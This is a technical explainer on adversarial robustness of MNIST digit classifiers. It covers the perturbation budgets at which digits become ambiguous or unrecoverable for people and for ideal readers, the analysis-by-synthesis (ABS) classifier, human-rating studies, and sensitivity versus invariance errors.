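Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, developed a way to find the missing stroke by calculation. They wanted to explain a network's answer partly by what is absent from the image. Their method looks for a small amount of ink δ that would change the answer if someone added it:

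minimise c · f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖1 + ‖δ‖2² + γ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖2²

The first term, f, falls as the network's score for another digit overtakes its score for the original. The next two terms limit the amount of added ink and the number of pixels it covers. AE is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary digits reconstructs unusual images badly, so the last term penalises additions that make the image look less like a digit. The constants c, β and γ set the terms' relative weights.

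For one handwritten 3, the method found that adding a short horizontal line at the top would make the network classify it as a 5. The method is close to a minimum-norm attack, except that it can only add ink and it penalises scattered specks. It uses the network's scores to determine when the digit has changed, so the result does not show that people would see a 5. But the added line is a recognisable part of a 5, and people did see a 5 when Tramèr and colleagues changed 20 pixels of a 3.

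Wei and colleagues steered an image generator towards the border between two chosen digits and had people read the images. They counted an image as a success if at least 80% of readers chose one of the two digits and each digit received at least 10% of the answers. The success rate was above 35% for 1 and 7, 1 and 2, and 4 and 9, but below 3% for 1 and 8, 2 and 9, and 7 and 8.

The high rates for 1 and 7 and for 4 and 9 fit the idea that a single stroke separates the digits in each pair. The low rate for 1 and 8 also makes sense because an 8 has two loops and a 1 has none. A 1 with a partly finished loop could easily look like a third digit or like nothing in particular. The reason for the success with 1 and 2 is less obvious, though a 1 with a flag at the top and a foot at the bottom can look like a narrow 2.

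These rates measure how easily the generator produced ambiguous images, which is not quite the same as how close two digits are. Two digits could differ by only a few pixels and still yield few ambiguous images if people switch abruptly from one reading to the other. Each image had about six readers, so one person choosing the less popular digit was enough to meet the 10% requirement. This makes the rates look higher than they would with more readers, but it probably can't explain a more than tenfold difference between pairs. Because the images had no original digit to compare them with, the experiment gives no perturbation budget for any pair.

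*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* reports that some pairs were easier than others for the relabelling program too. The researchers therefore doubted that one perturbation budget can suit every image in the dataset.

### How far these results pin down the human limit

Each successful edit puts an upper bound on ε*(x) for one digit. To describe the whole test set, define

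F(ε) = share of test digits with ε*(x) ≤ ε

The success rate of edits at a budget of ε is then a lower estimate of F(ε), because a better edit might have worked where one failed. The hand edits suggest that F is at least 26% at an L∞ budget of 0.3 and at least 88% at 0.4, so the median human limit, the budget at which F reaches one half, is very likely below 0.4.

The results at 0.4 also show that a weak search can underestimate how many digits can be changed. If Tramèr and colleagues had tested only the program's images, they would have estimated that about 37% of digits can change within that budget. Hand edits within the same budget raised the figure to 88%. The estimate at 0.3 could also be too low, because a more skilful editor might find changes that both the author and the program missed.

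Having a single author make the edits is a smaller weakness than having only 50 images. Other people judged the results, so the author's view of what an image showed did not count towards the success rate. A more skilful editor could only have raised the lower estimate. With 50 images, however, the 26% is compatible with a true rate for this editor of about 16% to 40%, and the 88% with a true rate of about 76% to 94%.

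For L0, the program succeeded about half the time, changing an average of 26 pixels, which suggests that the median human limit is at most a few dozen pixels. The hand edits by Sharif and colleagues support this estimate, since after an average of 35 changes the original digit no longer got the most votes on any of the 75 images. Tramèr and colleagues' table gives no success rate for hand edits in L0, so it doesn't show how much better a person would have done than the program.

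The L0 edits also give a rough upper bound on the L2 change needed to make people read a different digit, though neither team tested people on digits using L2. The program marks only pixels that differ by more than half the brightness range, so changing 25 of them gives an L2 size between 2.5 and 5. The FGSM haze in Harding and colleagues' experiment averaged roughly 8 to 11 in L2, depending on clipping, and people still read most of those digits correctly.

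None of these experiments establishes the smallest change that makes people read a different digit. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that fooling people may become impossible at lower budgets than theirs. For L∞, the program always used the full budget of 0.3 or 0.4, and neither team tried to relabel digits with a smaller one, so a digit that people read differently at 0.3 could already have changed at 0.2.

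## At what budget does the original digit become unrecoverable in principle?

People misread many of the hand-edited digits, but a better reader might read them correctly. At some budgets, however, an attacker can turn two different digits into exactly the same image. No reader could then tell from the image which digit it came from, even with unlimited computing time and a perfect knowledge of handwriting.

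### Grey squares and blank squares

All digits become unrecoverable at the same L∞ budget, 0.5. Every pixel starts between 0 and 1, so it is never more than 0.5 from mid-grey, and the attacker can set all 784 pixels to 0.5 whatever the digit was. A reader who sees this grey square can do no better than always guess the most common digit, which is right about one time in ten.

Real classifiers can score far below one in ten at smaller budgets. The undefended network in *Evasion Attacks* was 0.41% accurate at a budget of 0.3, because PGD searches for images that that specific network gets wrong. The grey square requires no knowledge of the reader and works equally well against a person.

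This limit also helps testers catch weak attacks. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommend checking that accuracy falls to the level of random guessing at high distortion. For MNIST in L∞, 0.5 is high enough. If a classifier still scores well above 10% under attack at that budget, the attack is weaker than replacing every image with the grey square. The guide also recommends raising the budget until the attack succeeds on every image. The one-step L2 attack fails both checks, because it never fooled Madry's network on half of the digits, however large the change.

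In L2 and L0, an attacker can destroy a digit more cheaply by erasing its ink. For an average image, with 60 pixels of solid ink and 80 greys spread evenly between 0 and 1, the costs are roughly these:

| Norm | Turning the image uniformly grey | Erasing all the ink |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.5 | 1 |
| L2 | 13.5 | 9.3 |
| L0 | nearly 784 pixels | 140 pixels |

Erasing a digit's ink changes about 18% of the pixels, with fewer for a thin 1 and more for a fat 0. These are upper limits, since people already saw a different digit when Tramèr and colleagues' program changed an average of 26 pixels.

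### Just below 0.5

If every pixel were exactly 0 or 1, a reader could recover the entire image at any L∞ budget below 0.5 by rounding each pixel. At 0.49, for example, the background would be at most 0.49 and the ink at least 0.51. At 0.5, recovery would be impossible because an attacker could set every pixel to 0.5.

This abrupt change has a geometric explanation. An image is a point in a 784-dimensional cube, with one dimension per pixel. Purely black-and-white images are the corners of the cube, and the grey square is its centre, exactly 0.5 from every corner in L∞. MNIST images lie near the corners but not quite at them. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) suggests that this is why its attack found fewer independent directions for MNIST images than for CIFAR-10 photographs in which a change fools the network. It found fewer than 30 for more than 95% of the MNIST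 test images, and more than 50 for every CIFAR-10 image.

Rounding doesn't fully restore a real MNIST digit because some of its pixels are grey. An attacker with budget ε can choose how a pixel rounds if it starts within ε of the midpoint. If a digit has 80 grey pixels with evenly spread values, the attacker controls about 16 of them at a budget of 0.1, 48 at 0.3 and 64 at 0.4.

Forty-eight pixels would be more than enough to relabel most digits if the attacker could choose them freely. But grey pixels mostly lie along the edges of strokes, so changing how they round thickens or thins the strokes and perhaps closes a narrow gap. Such changes can't draw a new bar across empty background. This probably explains why Schott and colleagues' network with rounded input resisted L∞ attacks fairly well but wasn't immune to them.

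### When two digits share a midpoint

An attacker can defeat a reader without turning every digit into the same image. Suppose a 4 and a 9 are a distance D apart. Averaging them pixel by pixel gives an image at a distance of D/2 from each, in L2 or L∞. (In L0, the average differs from both originals at every pixel where they disagree. The attacker instead copies half of those pixels from the 9 and leaves the other half as they are in the 4.)

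If the budget is at least D/2, half the distance between the 4 and the 9, the attacker can replace either digit with the midpoint between them. The reader then sees the same image in both cases, so either answer is wrong for one of the originals. Answering at random doesn't help, because the chances of saying "4" and of saying "9" can't add up to more than one. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, call such a pair of originals adversarially indistinguishable.

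The midpoint argument also connects this limit with the human one. In Tramèr and colleagues' example, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5. Changing only ten of those pixels gives an image that is ten pixels from each. If somebody could have written that 5 in the first place, a budget of ten pixels is enough to prevent any reader from reliably telling which digit was the original. So whenever a relabelled digit could also occur as an original, no reader can reliably recover both digits once the budget reaches half the size of the change that turns one into the other.

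This doesn't carry over directly to the L∞ edits. At a budget of 0.3 or 0.4, some of the new digit's strokes are pale, whereas ordinary MNIST digits are written in nearly full ink. A reader who knows this can tell that the relabelled image is not an original.

### How close the classes come in L∞

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how close MNIST digits of different classes come to each other. They found the L∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image with a different label, and the smallest was 0.737. The smallest distance from a test image to a training image with a different label was 0.812.

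The closest two training digits of different classes are about 0.74 apart in L∞ distance. Two different images in pure black and white would be 1 apart, but these digits have grey pixels, and no pixel is solid ink in one and empty background in the other. Their midpoint is about 0.369 from each, so that is the smallest L∞ budget at which any two training digits of different classes can be perturbed into the same image.

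The usual budget of 0.3 is slightly below this limit. Yang and colleagues describe the distances in their datasets as three to seven times the typical budget, but for MNIST they take that budget to be 0.1. At 0.4, the two digits in the closest training pair can be perturbed into the same image, but no test digit can be perturbed into the same image as a training digit of another class. Yang and colleagues don't report distances between test digits.

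They also prove a converse. A dataset is r-separated if images of different classes are always at least 2r apart. For any such dataset, a simple rule reads every image correctly under any change smaller than r:

g(x′) = the class whose nearest member is closest to x′

Suppose the original was a 3 and the attacker moved it by less than r. The original is then less than r from the altered image. Every image of a different digit is at least 2r from the original, so it is more than r from the altered image, and the rule classifies the altered image as a 3. For the MNIST training set, r is about 0.369.

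The rule needs a list of all the possible originals, which no reader of new handwriting has. Yang and colleagues accept that measurements on a finite dataset don't guarantee perfect results on other digits. They also trained an ordinary network on data that included the test images, which they call an unfair advantage, and it classified 99.98% of the digits correctly under attack at 0.1. This shows that a network can represent a suitable rule, but not that it could learn one from other people's handwriting.

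*Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) raises the related objection that the training digit nearest to an image may belong to the wrong class, even though separation guarantees that no digit of another class lies very close to the image. Schott and colleagues' nearest-neighbour classifier misread about 3% of the unaltered test digits.

Two digits can also look alike despite a large L∞ distance. If a single pixel is solid ink in one image and background in the other, their distance is 1, so two nearly identical 3s can be as far apart as a 3 and an 8. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) gives MNIST as a case where the classes may have no safe margin between them, because a 3 is easy to turn into an 8. This doesn't contradict the measured separation, which covers only digits that people happened to write, whereas the example concerns what an attacker could make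 from them.

### Counting the unavoidable errors

The closest pair shows the budget at which conflicts between digits begin. Counting the conflicting pairs would overstate how many errors they force on a reader. One odd 7 might conflict with fifty different 3s, and a reader could avoid all fifty conflicts by accepting an error on that 7.

Bhagoji and colleagues solved this by pairing each image with at most one other. They took 2,000 training images of a 3 and 2,000 of a 7 and searched for the largest set of indistinguishable pairs. Any reader will get at least one image in each pair wrong. If the search found 400 pairs, for example, any reader would get at least 400 of the 4,000 images wrong, or 10%.

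The general result comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as cheaply as possible. Here, moving a 3 onto a 7 costs nothing if the two are indistinguishable and 1 if they aren't. With C as the lowest average cost, and both digits equally common,

lowest possible error = (1 − C) / 2

In the example, 1,600 of the 2,000 3s have no free partner, so C is 0.8 and the lowest possible error is again 10%. The theorem also guarantees that some classifier achieves this error, so the bound can't be improved for these images. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses the same branch of mathematics to derive limits from the overall distribution of each class.

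For 3s and 7s with perturbations measured in L∞, the lowest possible error was almost always zero until the budget reached 0.5, where it jumped to one half, the same as guessing between the two digits. We would expect this jump because the images are nearly black and white. Their grey edges allow a few pairs of digits to be changed into the same image at smaller budgets, but too few to matter for the average error.

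### A gradual limit in L2

The L2 budget at which digits become indistinguishable varies from digit to digit. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) reports the average distance from a digit to the nearest one of another class. It is shortest for 1s, at 4.33, followed by 9s at 5.15, and longest for 0s, at 7.07. Halving these distances suggests that a typical 1 and its nearest digit of another class can be perturbed into the same image at a budget of about 2.2, and a typical 0 and its nearest at about 3.5.

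They also extended the count of unavoidable errors to more than two classes. Let qv be the probability that a reader gets image v right under the worst attack. The best reader solves

maximise: the average of qv over all images

subject to: the sum of qv over S is at most 1, for every set S of images from different classes that an attacker can turn into one common image

With three classes, the lowest possible error depends on whether images can be made identical only in pairs or all three at once. If three images, one from each class, are 6 apart from one another in L2, a budget of 3 is enough to turn any two of them into their midpoint, and the best possible reader can then be right half the time on each image. At a budget of about 3.46, which is 6/√3, all three can become the same image, and the best possible reader is right only a third of the time. On MNIST, these three-way overlaps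 made no difference to the results until the lowest possible error had passed 40%.

For the digits 1, 4 and 7, the lowest possible errors were as follows. The test column covers 1,000 images of each digit.

| Budget ε (L2) | Training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| 2.5 | 2.60% | 1.49% |
| 3 | 10.98% | 7.73% |
| 3.5 | 25.87% | 21.81% |
| 4 | not reported | 39.87% |

Guessing among three digits gives an error of 67%, so even at a budget of 4 the best reader would do much better than chance. But the lowest possible error depends on how many images are in the set, because each extra image may conflict with others. At a budget of 3, it is 8.77% for the first 1,000 training images of each digit and 10.98% for the full training set. It would probably be higher still for all the 1s, 4s and 7s that people might write.

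Dai and colleagues compared the digits two at a time at a budget of 3 and found that 9 was much harder to tell apart from 4 and from 7 than most digits were from each other. The pair 1 and 7 didn't stand out, even though 1s are close to other digits. This may be because a few thin 7s are the nearest neighbours of a great many 1s, so a reader could get those 7s wrong and still get nearly all the 1s right.

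Trained networks fail long before these limits. According to Dai and colleagues, the best certified network for MNIST had an error of 27% at an L2 budget of 1.52 and 44% at 2. They give the lowest possible error at both budgets as zero, though their own result for the digits 1, 4 and 7 shows that it is very slightly above zero at 2. Bhagoji and colleagues found that adversarial training on 3s and 7s stopped converging above a budget of 3.8. They suspect that above that budget too many digits lie close to the boundary between the classes.

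However, people correctly read most of Harding and colleagues' hazy digits, which had been changed by roughly 8 to 11 in L2. This is consistent with the table, which assumes an attacker who always sends the most confusing image available. FGSM doesn't search for midpoints between digits, and most changes of that size leave the original digit well away from any other.

### Recoverable but not recognisable

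So far, a digit has counted as recoverable if some reader could work out the original label, but that reader may see something quite different from what people see. Suppose an attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.4 wants to turn a 3 into an 8. The attacker fades the 3 from 1 to 0.6 and adds the missing strokes on the left at 0.4, leaving the rest of the background black. Every real stroke is still brighter than every false one, so rounding at 0.5 removes the false strokes and restores the 3. A person sees two fairly similar greys on black, which together form an 8.

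The false strokes have a brightness of ε and the real ones 1 − ε, so they differ by 1 − 2ε. When ε is above one third, the false strokes are closer in brightness to the real ink than to the black background. At a budget of 0.3, they are 0.3 from the background and 0.4 from the ink, while at 0.4 they are 0.4 from the background and only 0.2 from the ink.

If people group strokes by similar brightness, that might help explain why they saw a new digit in 88% of Tramèr and colleagues' hand edits at a budget of 0.4, but far less often at 0.3. This explanation applies most directly to new digits that need only extra ink, though the tipping point is the same when the attacker also has to hide an old stroke by brightening the background beside it. Nobody has tested whether people's answers change at a budget of one third.

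Most MNIST digits are still recoverable at a budget of 0.4. The certified network by Zhang and colleagues gives the original label for 87% of the test digits under any change of that size, including changes that would make people see another digit.

A very faint digit can also be recoverable without being recognisable. If an attacker with a budget of 0.49 moves every pixel of a black-and-white digit towards mid-grey, the ink is then at 0.51 and the background at 0.49. In the image file these are brightness levels 130 and 125 out of 255, which a program can easily separate. Whether a person can read the digit depends on their contrast threshold, the lowest contrast at which they can identify a symbol of that size. Eye specialists measure this with the Pelli–Robson chart, on which letters of equal size become steadily fainter.

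A contrast threshold wouldn't predict how people read the 3 that became an 8, though, because both sets of strokes are easy to see and their answer depends on which ones they take to be part of the digit. Pixel values are also only a rough guide to contrast, because screens don't convert them to light proportionally and room lighting affects it too.

People can also recognise digits at budgets where no reader is guaranteed to recover the original. Swapping black and white changes every pixel of a purely black-and-white digit by 1, the largest possible amount, yet the result is still easy to read. The same L∞ budget of 1 would also let an attacker replace the digit with any other.

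Recovering a digit by rounding also depends on knowing about the attack. An 8 written with a pen that ran dry halfway might have some strokes at 0.6 and others at 0.4. Rounding would turn it into a 3, even though a person who read it as an 8 would be right.

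## Do attacks on more robust classifiers produce digits that look ambiguous to people?

If a classifier gave the same answer as people for every possible image, an attacker could fool it only by changing which digit people see. The smallest successful attack would stop just after the classifier's answer changed, where people would also be torn between two digits. So we can check whether a classifier reads digits as people do by attacking it and looking at the resulting images. Measuring the size of the change isn't enough, because a classifier could withstand large changes and still be fooled by specks that don't resemble any other digit.

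Schott and colleagues' definition of solving MNIST requires a classifier with at least 99% accuracy whose adversarial examples start to look as if they could belong to either class. They built their analysis-by-synthesis classifier, ABS, with that goal in mind.

### How ABS classifies a digit

For each digit, ABS learns a variational autoencoder, a small network that generates images from short codes. The network for 3s trains only on 3s. Its codes are lists of eight numbers, and different codes presumably give 3s with different slants, widths and curves.

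To classify an image x, ABS asks how well each of the ten networks can draw it. Write Gy(z) for the image that the network for digit y draws from code z. The score for digit y is

ℓy(x) = max over z of [ −‖Gy(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − K(z) ] + C

The first term falls as the squared L2 distance between the drawing and the image grows. K(z) is a penalty that grows as the code z becomes less typical, and σ and C are constants. The score approximates the logarithm of the likelihood, which is how probable the image would be if someone had set out to write the digit y. ABS picks the digit with the highest score.

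To find the best code for each digit, ABS tries 8,000 random codes and improves the best of them in 50 gradient steps. An autoencoder also has an encoder that estimates the code directly from the image, which would be much faster. But the encoder is a neural network that an attacker could fool, so ABS uses it only in training.

### Why the scores change gradually

Suppose the image is a 3. Let a be its L2 distance from the best drawing of a 3, and d its distance from the closest drawing of any other digit. A change of L2 size ε can move the image at most ε further from the first drawing and at most ε closer to any rival. If we ignore the penalty K, the 3 still wins as long as a + ε is less than d − ε, so no attack can succeed below

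ε = (d − a) / 2

For example, an image at distance 3 from its own drawing and 5 from the nearest rival is safe against any change smaller than 1. The penalty reduces this guaranteed radius somewhat, because the rival drawing might come from a more typical code.

An ordinary network's layers can amplify a small change in the image into a large change in the scores.

Schott and colleagues calculated an average L2 radius of 0.690. On the simplified formula, this means that the nearest wrong drawing is typically about 1.4 further from the image than the right one. An earlier method by Hein and Andriushchenko guaranteed an average of 0.48 at a similar accuracy. In L∞, ABS has a median guarantee of only 0.06, partly because small changes add up when every pixel can change. An L∞ change of 0.06 can have an L2 size of nearly 1.7.

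The guarantee holds only if the search finds the closest drawing of every rival digit, since missing one makes d, and so the radius, too large. Schott and colleagues think their search comes very near the optimum because it explores a smooth space with only eight dimensions. Ten runs with different random seeds gave an uncertainty of 0.005 in the average, so the search is consistent, though in principle every run could miss the same drawings.

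### What the smallest attacks look like

For each classifier, Schott and colleagues picked a random test image of each digit and showed the smallest L2 change that any of their attacks found. To avoid showing only the most favourable examples, they also sampled attacked digits at random from each quarter of the range of perturbation sizes, in all three norms.

The changes that fooled the ordinary network and the network with rounded input were almost invisible. Fooling Madry's adversarially trained network took changes that were easy to see but made little sense as handwriting. Some of the images that fooled the nearest-neighbour classifier were blends of two digits. With ABS, the altered image often seemed to lie between the original digit and the one ABS classified it as.

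The median successful attack has a similar L2 size on Madry's network and the ordinary one, 1.4 and 1.1, so size can't explain why the change is so much more obvious on Madry's. The way the change is distributed probably does. An L2 change of 1.1 spread evenly over the image shifts each pixel by only about 0.04. Nearly all attacks that change no pixel by more than 0.3 fail on Madry's network, so an L2 attack on it usually has to change at least a few pixels by more than that. This would produce a handful of distinct marks, and nothing would make them fall where another digit has a stroke.

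The formula for ABS suggests why its attacks look different. If the search has found the best drawings, the change that most quickly raises the score of a rival digit c relative to the original digit y has the direction

Gc(zc) − Gy(zy)

This is the rival drawing minus the original one, so it adds ink where only the rival has a stroke and removes ink where only the original has one. Both drawings are black in the margins, so nothing changes there. For example, a 4 and its best drawing as a 9 might differ only by a line across the top. The attack brightens that line, and the scores become equal when it reaches about half strength (again ignoring the penalty). A person then sees a 4 with a grey line closing its top, which could easily pass for a 9.

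The nearest-neighbour classifier works similarly, but with training images instead of drawings, so its answer changes halfway between two real digits. However, it can't redraw those digits to fit the image. The closest 9 in the training set may differ from the 4 in slant and thickness as well as in the line across the top, and an attack that moves towards that 9 changes all of these at once. This may be why only some of the attacked digits for this classifier look like blends.

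The ABS median of 2.3 also fits the idea of a midpoint, since Dai and colleagues' distances imply a range of about 2.2 to 3.5 for midpoints between real digits. We would expect the median to be near the low end of that range, because ABS can generate a rival digit that is closer to the image than any digit in the dataset.

All of this rests on the researchers' own impression of the pictures. Their wording also varies. In the abstract they describe "most" of the adversarial examples as strongly perturbed towards the perceptual boundary, in the list of contributions they say that "many" carry meaning for people, and in a caption they write "often". They also knew which digit ABS had reported, and someone who expects a 9 will find it easier to see one. A better test would show the images to people who don't know the classifier's answer and count how often their answers split between the two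 digits.

The attack that Schott and colleagues designed for ABS mixes 1% of a drawing of another digit into the image at each step, so it could have produced blends whether or not ABS classifies digits as people do. But its median perturbation was 2.7, compared with 2.4 for DeepFool with estimated gradients and 2.6 for the Boundary Attack, neither of which blends the image towards a drawing. For many digits, then, the smallest change must have come from an attack that was not designed to make the image look ambiguous.

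A stronger attack could still undermine the claim by finding smaller changes that are much less meaningful than the ones in the pictures. This could happen, for example, if the network for 9s can generate shapes that no person would call a 9, because ABS would then classify such an image as a 9. Schott and colleagues accept that better attacks may exist, and they planned to release the trained model so that others could look for them.

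### Noise that classifiers read as a digit

A classifier can also assign a digit to an image in which people see none. Schott and colleagues looked for such images by starting from random noise and following the gradient until a classifier gave a chosen digit a probability of at least 0.9. The ordinary network and Madry's network both classified unrecognisable images as a 1 with at least this probability. ABS did not confidently classify images unlike any digit.

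Part of the problem could be the usual conversion of scores into probabilities. It makes the ten probabilities add up to 1, so one digit can get nearly all of the probability even if every score is very low. Schott and colleagues therefore added a constant η:

p(y | x) = (exp(α ℓy(x)) + η) / Σc (exp(α ℓc(x)) + η)

When all ten scores are low, η dominates and each digit gets about 10%. The ordinary and Madry networks used the same formula, with constants set so that the median confidence on unaltered test digits was 0.9. The noise therefore received as much confidence as a typical handwritten digit. Adding η to ordinary networks did not improve their results on unrecognisable images.

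The reason ABS resists these images doesn't depend on how good the attack was. Uniform random noise is an L2 distance of about 16 from a typical digit, whereas erasing all the ink from an average digit is a change of only about 9.3. Noise is therefore far from every drawing ABS can make, so all ten scores are very low. To raise the score for a 1, an attacker has to bring the image closer to a drawing of a 1, which gradually makes it look like one. The generative network could still draw something odd.

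Random noise added to a real digit is a milder case. Gaussian noise had to reach a median L2 size of 10.9 before ABS misclassified the digit, compared with 5.2 for the ordinary network. With salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, the medians were 182.5 pixels for ABS (nearly a quarter of the image), 44 for the ordinary network and 13.5 for Madry's. No one tested people on these images, but people could read most of Harding and colleagues' hazy digits, which had changed by a similar amount in L2. Haze computed against a network probably affects people much like random noise does, so ABS may not be any better than people at reading noisy digits.

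### Digits on which classifiers disagree

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, asked people to judge images that two classifiers read as different digits. For classifiers A and B and the digits 7 and 3, they searched for an image with a high value of

c(x) = min { pA(7), 1 − pA(3), pB(3), 1 − pB(7) }

The smallest of the four terms sets c, so c is high only when A rates a 7 as likely and a 3 as unlikely, while B does the reverse. The search starts from random noise and changes the pixels to raise c. Because there is no original digit, it needs no perturbation budget and no assumption that the original label still holds. At least one of the two classifiers must be wrong about the resulting image, and people's answers show which.

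They compared nine classifiers, including ABS, Madry's network, a similar network trained against L2 changes, and several ordinary networks. They also included the Gaussian KDE, which scores an image by its closeness to all the training examples of a digit, like a smoothed version of the nearest-neighbour classifier. From the 36 possible pairs of classifiers, they selected 720 images with high values of c and added 100 ordinary test digits. Thirty people rated all 820 images, giving each digit a probability from 0 to 100% on a five-point scale. They could give several digits a high rating or give every digit zero, so the experiment could record both uncertainty between digits and failure to see any digit.

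When both classifiers in a pair were ordinary networks, the images looked meaningless. One of these networks had been trained with letters, scrambled digits and patches of photographs as examples of non-digits, but it still assigned digit labels to images that people couldn't recognise. When ABS or the Gaussian KDE was paired with an ordinary or adversarially trained network, the image was almost always a recognisable digit, and it matched the prediction of ABS or the KDE. Images made with the L2-trained network showed traces of digits, which tended to match its predictions.

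The ratings largely matched these impressions. Golan and colleagues measured the correlation between each classifier's probabilities and each person's ratings. ABS had the highest average correlation, followed by the Gaussian KDE, then a classifier that compares reconstructions of the image, and then the L2-trained network. Madry's L∞-trained network was among those with significantly lower correlations. Resistance to large L∞ changes evidently doesn't make a network classify unfamiliar images as people do, although training against L2 changes seems to help somewhat.

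Golan and colleagues selected images by the value of c, not for looking unlike digits, and targeted each digit equally often, so a classifier could be credited when its answer was visible in the image. Dujmović and colleagues, in one experiment, first removed any evolved patterns that resembled the class the networks reported, which lowers the chance of finding agreement.

ABS still predicted a person's answers significantly less well than the average ratings of the other 29 people did. On the 100 ordinary test digits, it matched people's ratings less well than any of the ordinary or adversarially trained networks did. Its overall lead therefore depends on the mix of images, because classifiers disagreed on 88% of them.

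Golan and colleagues also tested other explanations for ABS's lead. ABS has a separate network for each digit, so they trained ten ordinary networks in the same way, but this didn't make their answers more like people's. Using features from a network trained on photographs didn't help either. They also started the search from real 3s, 7s and 8s instead of noise, which is closer to an attack on a digit. Most of the resulting images again looked like the digit that ABS reported, though the researchers judged this themselves rather than collecting ratings.

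Golan and colleagues prefer to start from noise for two reasons. Any visible stroke must then come from the classifiers, and misleading gradients show up as a failure to produce a confident answer. The second reason matters for ABS because they had to estimate its gradient by raising and lowering pixel values and measuring the effect, beginning with steps as large as the full brightness range. The search did produce images that ABS classified with confidence, which makes it less likely that ABS looked good only because the search had failed. It doesn't rule out smaller attacks on real digits, which they were not looking for.

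These ratings support ABS's confident classifications more than the claim that its failures look ambiguous to people. Most of the images that ABS classified with high confidence looked like the digit it assigned. To show that people hesitate where ABS's classification switches from one digit to another, an experiment would have to use images from that boundary and compare people's ratings for the two digits.

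It is also unclear how far the results extend beyond digits. Schott and colleagues report that a preliminary version of ABS reached only 54% accuracy on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. In Golan and colleagues' experiment with those photographs, the Gaussian KDE fell from second place to last, and a network that combined classification with a model of the images came first. Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026) announces a review of how researchers use the kind of images Golan and colleagues tested to tell competing models of the brain apart.

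### Do people hesitate where networks do?

Wei and colleagues tested images on the decision boundaries of ordinary classifiers, but not of ABS. They made some images that a single classifier scored as borderline, and others that two classifiers labelled differently, for example as a 3 and a 7. Golan and colleagues had used a similar method to make the second kind.

For about 80% of the images, at least four in five answers were one of the two intended digits. This suggests that networks and people have similar boundaries, but the result is partly due to the diffusion model that generated the images under the classifiers' guidance. That model had learned what handwritten digits look like, and Wei and colleagues added it because images made without one are often hard for people to recognise at all. It does part of what ABS's drawings do, by keeping the search close to real handwriting.

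A more direct comparison uses entropy, a measure that is zero when all the answers agree and grows as they spread over more digits. Wei and colleagues calculated it for people's answers to each image and for a network's ten probabilities. For one ordinary network, the rank correlation between the two was 0.08, so the network's uncertainty barely predicted which images people disagreed about. Their method selected images near a boundary, which may have lowered the correlation by limiting how much the network's uncertainty could vary.

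They then trained the network further on a mixture of ordinary digits and borderline images paired with people's answers. The correlation rose to 0.74, while accuracy on ordinary digits stayed nearly the same. Two networks can therefore be about equally accurate on MNIST but differ greatly in how closely their uncertainty matches people's. This result doesn't show whether the retrained network would also fail only on ambiguous digits when attacked.

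People can disagree about an image without any of them being unsure. Wei and colleagues tuned a separate copy of the network to each of 246 participants, which raised its accuracy in predicting that person's answers by about five percentage points on average and improved the predictions for 241 of them. Some of the disagreement must therefore come from lasting differences in how people read digits, and an image that splits a group evenly could look like a clear 3 to half of them and a clear 5 to the rest.

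## What goes wrong when a classifier is trained to ignore changes that people see?

Adversarial training rewards a network for giving the original label to every altered digit within the perturbation budget. If an alteration changes which digit people see, that label is wrong, and the network can learn to answer "3" for an image in which everyone sees a 5.

### Sensitivity errors and invariance errors

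Write f(x) for a classifier's answer to image x. As before, y is the original label and H is the human label, and suppose that the classifier reads the unaltered digit correctly. For a change Δ within the budget ε, the classifier can disagree with people in these ways:

sensitivity error: f(x + Δ) ≠ y, although H(x + Δ) = y

invariance error: f(x + Δ) = y, although H(x + Δ) is neither y nor "none"

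A classifier makes a sensitivity error when it labels a legible 7 as a 1 because of a grey haze. It makes an invariance error when changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5 but it still labels the image as a 3. Neither error is possible if people can't agree on the digit. The classifier can also be wrong in other ways, for example by switching its label from 3 to 8 when people now see a 5.

As is usual in this field, Tramèr and colleagues formally define sensitivity errors without reference to H, counting any change in the classifier's answer within the budget as an error. By that definition, a classifier makes an error even if it correctly changes its answer from 3 to 5 when people do.

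*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) introduced the idea of invariance errors but set no limit on how much an image could be changed. Tramèr and colleagues added a limit because such errors are trivial to find without one. If a classifier mislabels an ordinary 6 as an 8, that 6 would count as an altered version of every 8 in the dataset.

A test for one kind of error can miss the other completely. A program that answers "3" for every image never makes a sensitivity error, because its answer never changes. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* gives a less extreme example, in which a classifier has to tell which of two spheres a point is on. The spheres have the same centre in 500 dimensions, and their radii are 1 and 1.3. The classifier ignores ten coordinates when it measures a point's distance from the centre, but it still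 gets nearly every random point right.

An attacker who starts on the inner sphere can stretch the ten ignored coordinates until the point reaches the outer sphere. The classifier still labels it "inner", which is an invariance error. An attacker who starts on the outer sphere can cause a sensitivity error by moving the point along that sphere, enlarging the ignored coordinates and shrinking the others, until the classifier wrongly labels it "inner". Neither attack works from the other sphere, so a tester who looked only for sensitivity errors would find none on the inner sphere.

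### Why no single budget avoids both errors

A norm agrees with people about an image x if every image they read as the same digit as x is closer to x than every image they read as another digit. Pixel norms don't always agree with people in this sense. Changing 20 pixels turns the 3 above into a 5, but participants in Harding and colleagues' study correctly read 94.2% of digits in which the saliency-map attack had changed at least 54 pixels on average.

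Suppose the smallest change that relabels this 3 alters 20 pixels and turns it into a 5, so ε*(x) is 20. Suppose also that people still read the image as a 3 with 54 specks in the margin. A classifier that keeps its answer under any change of up to 19 pixels could still misread the image with the specks. If it is trained to keep its answer under any change of up to 54 pixels, it also has to answer "3" for the 5, which is only 20 pixels away.

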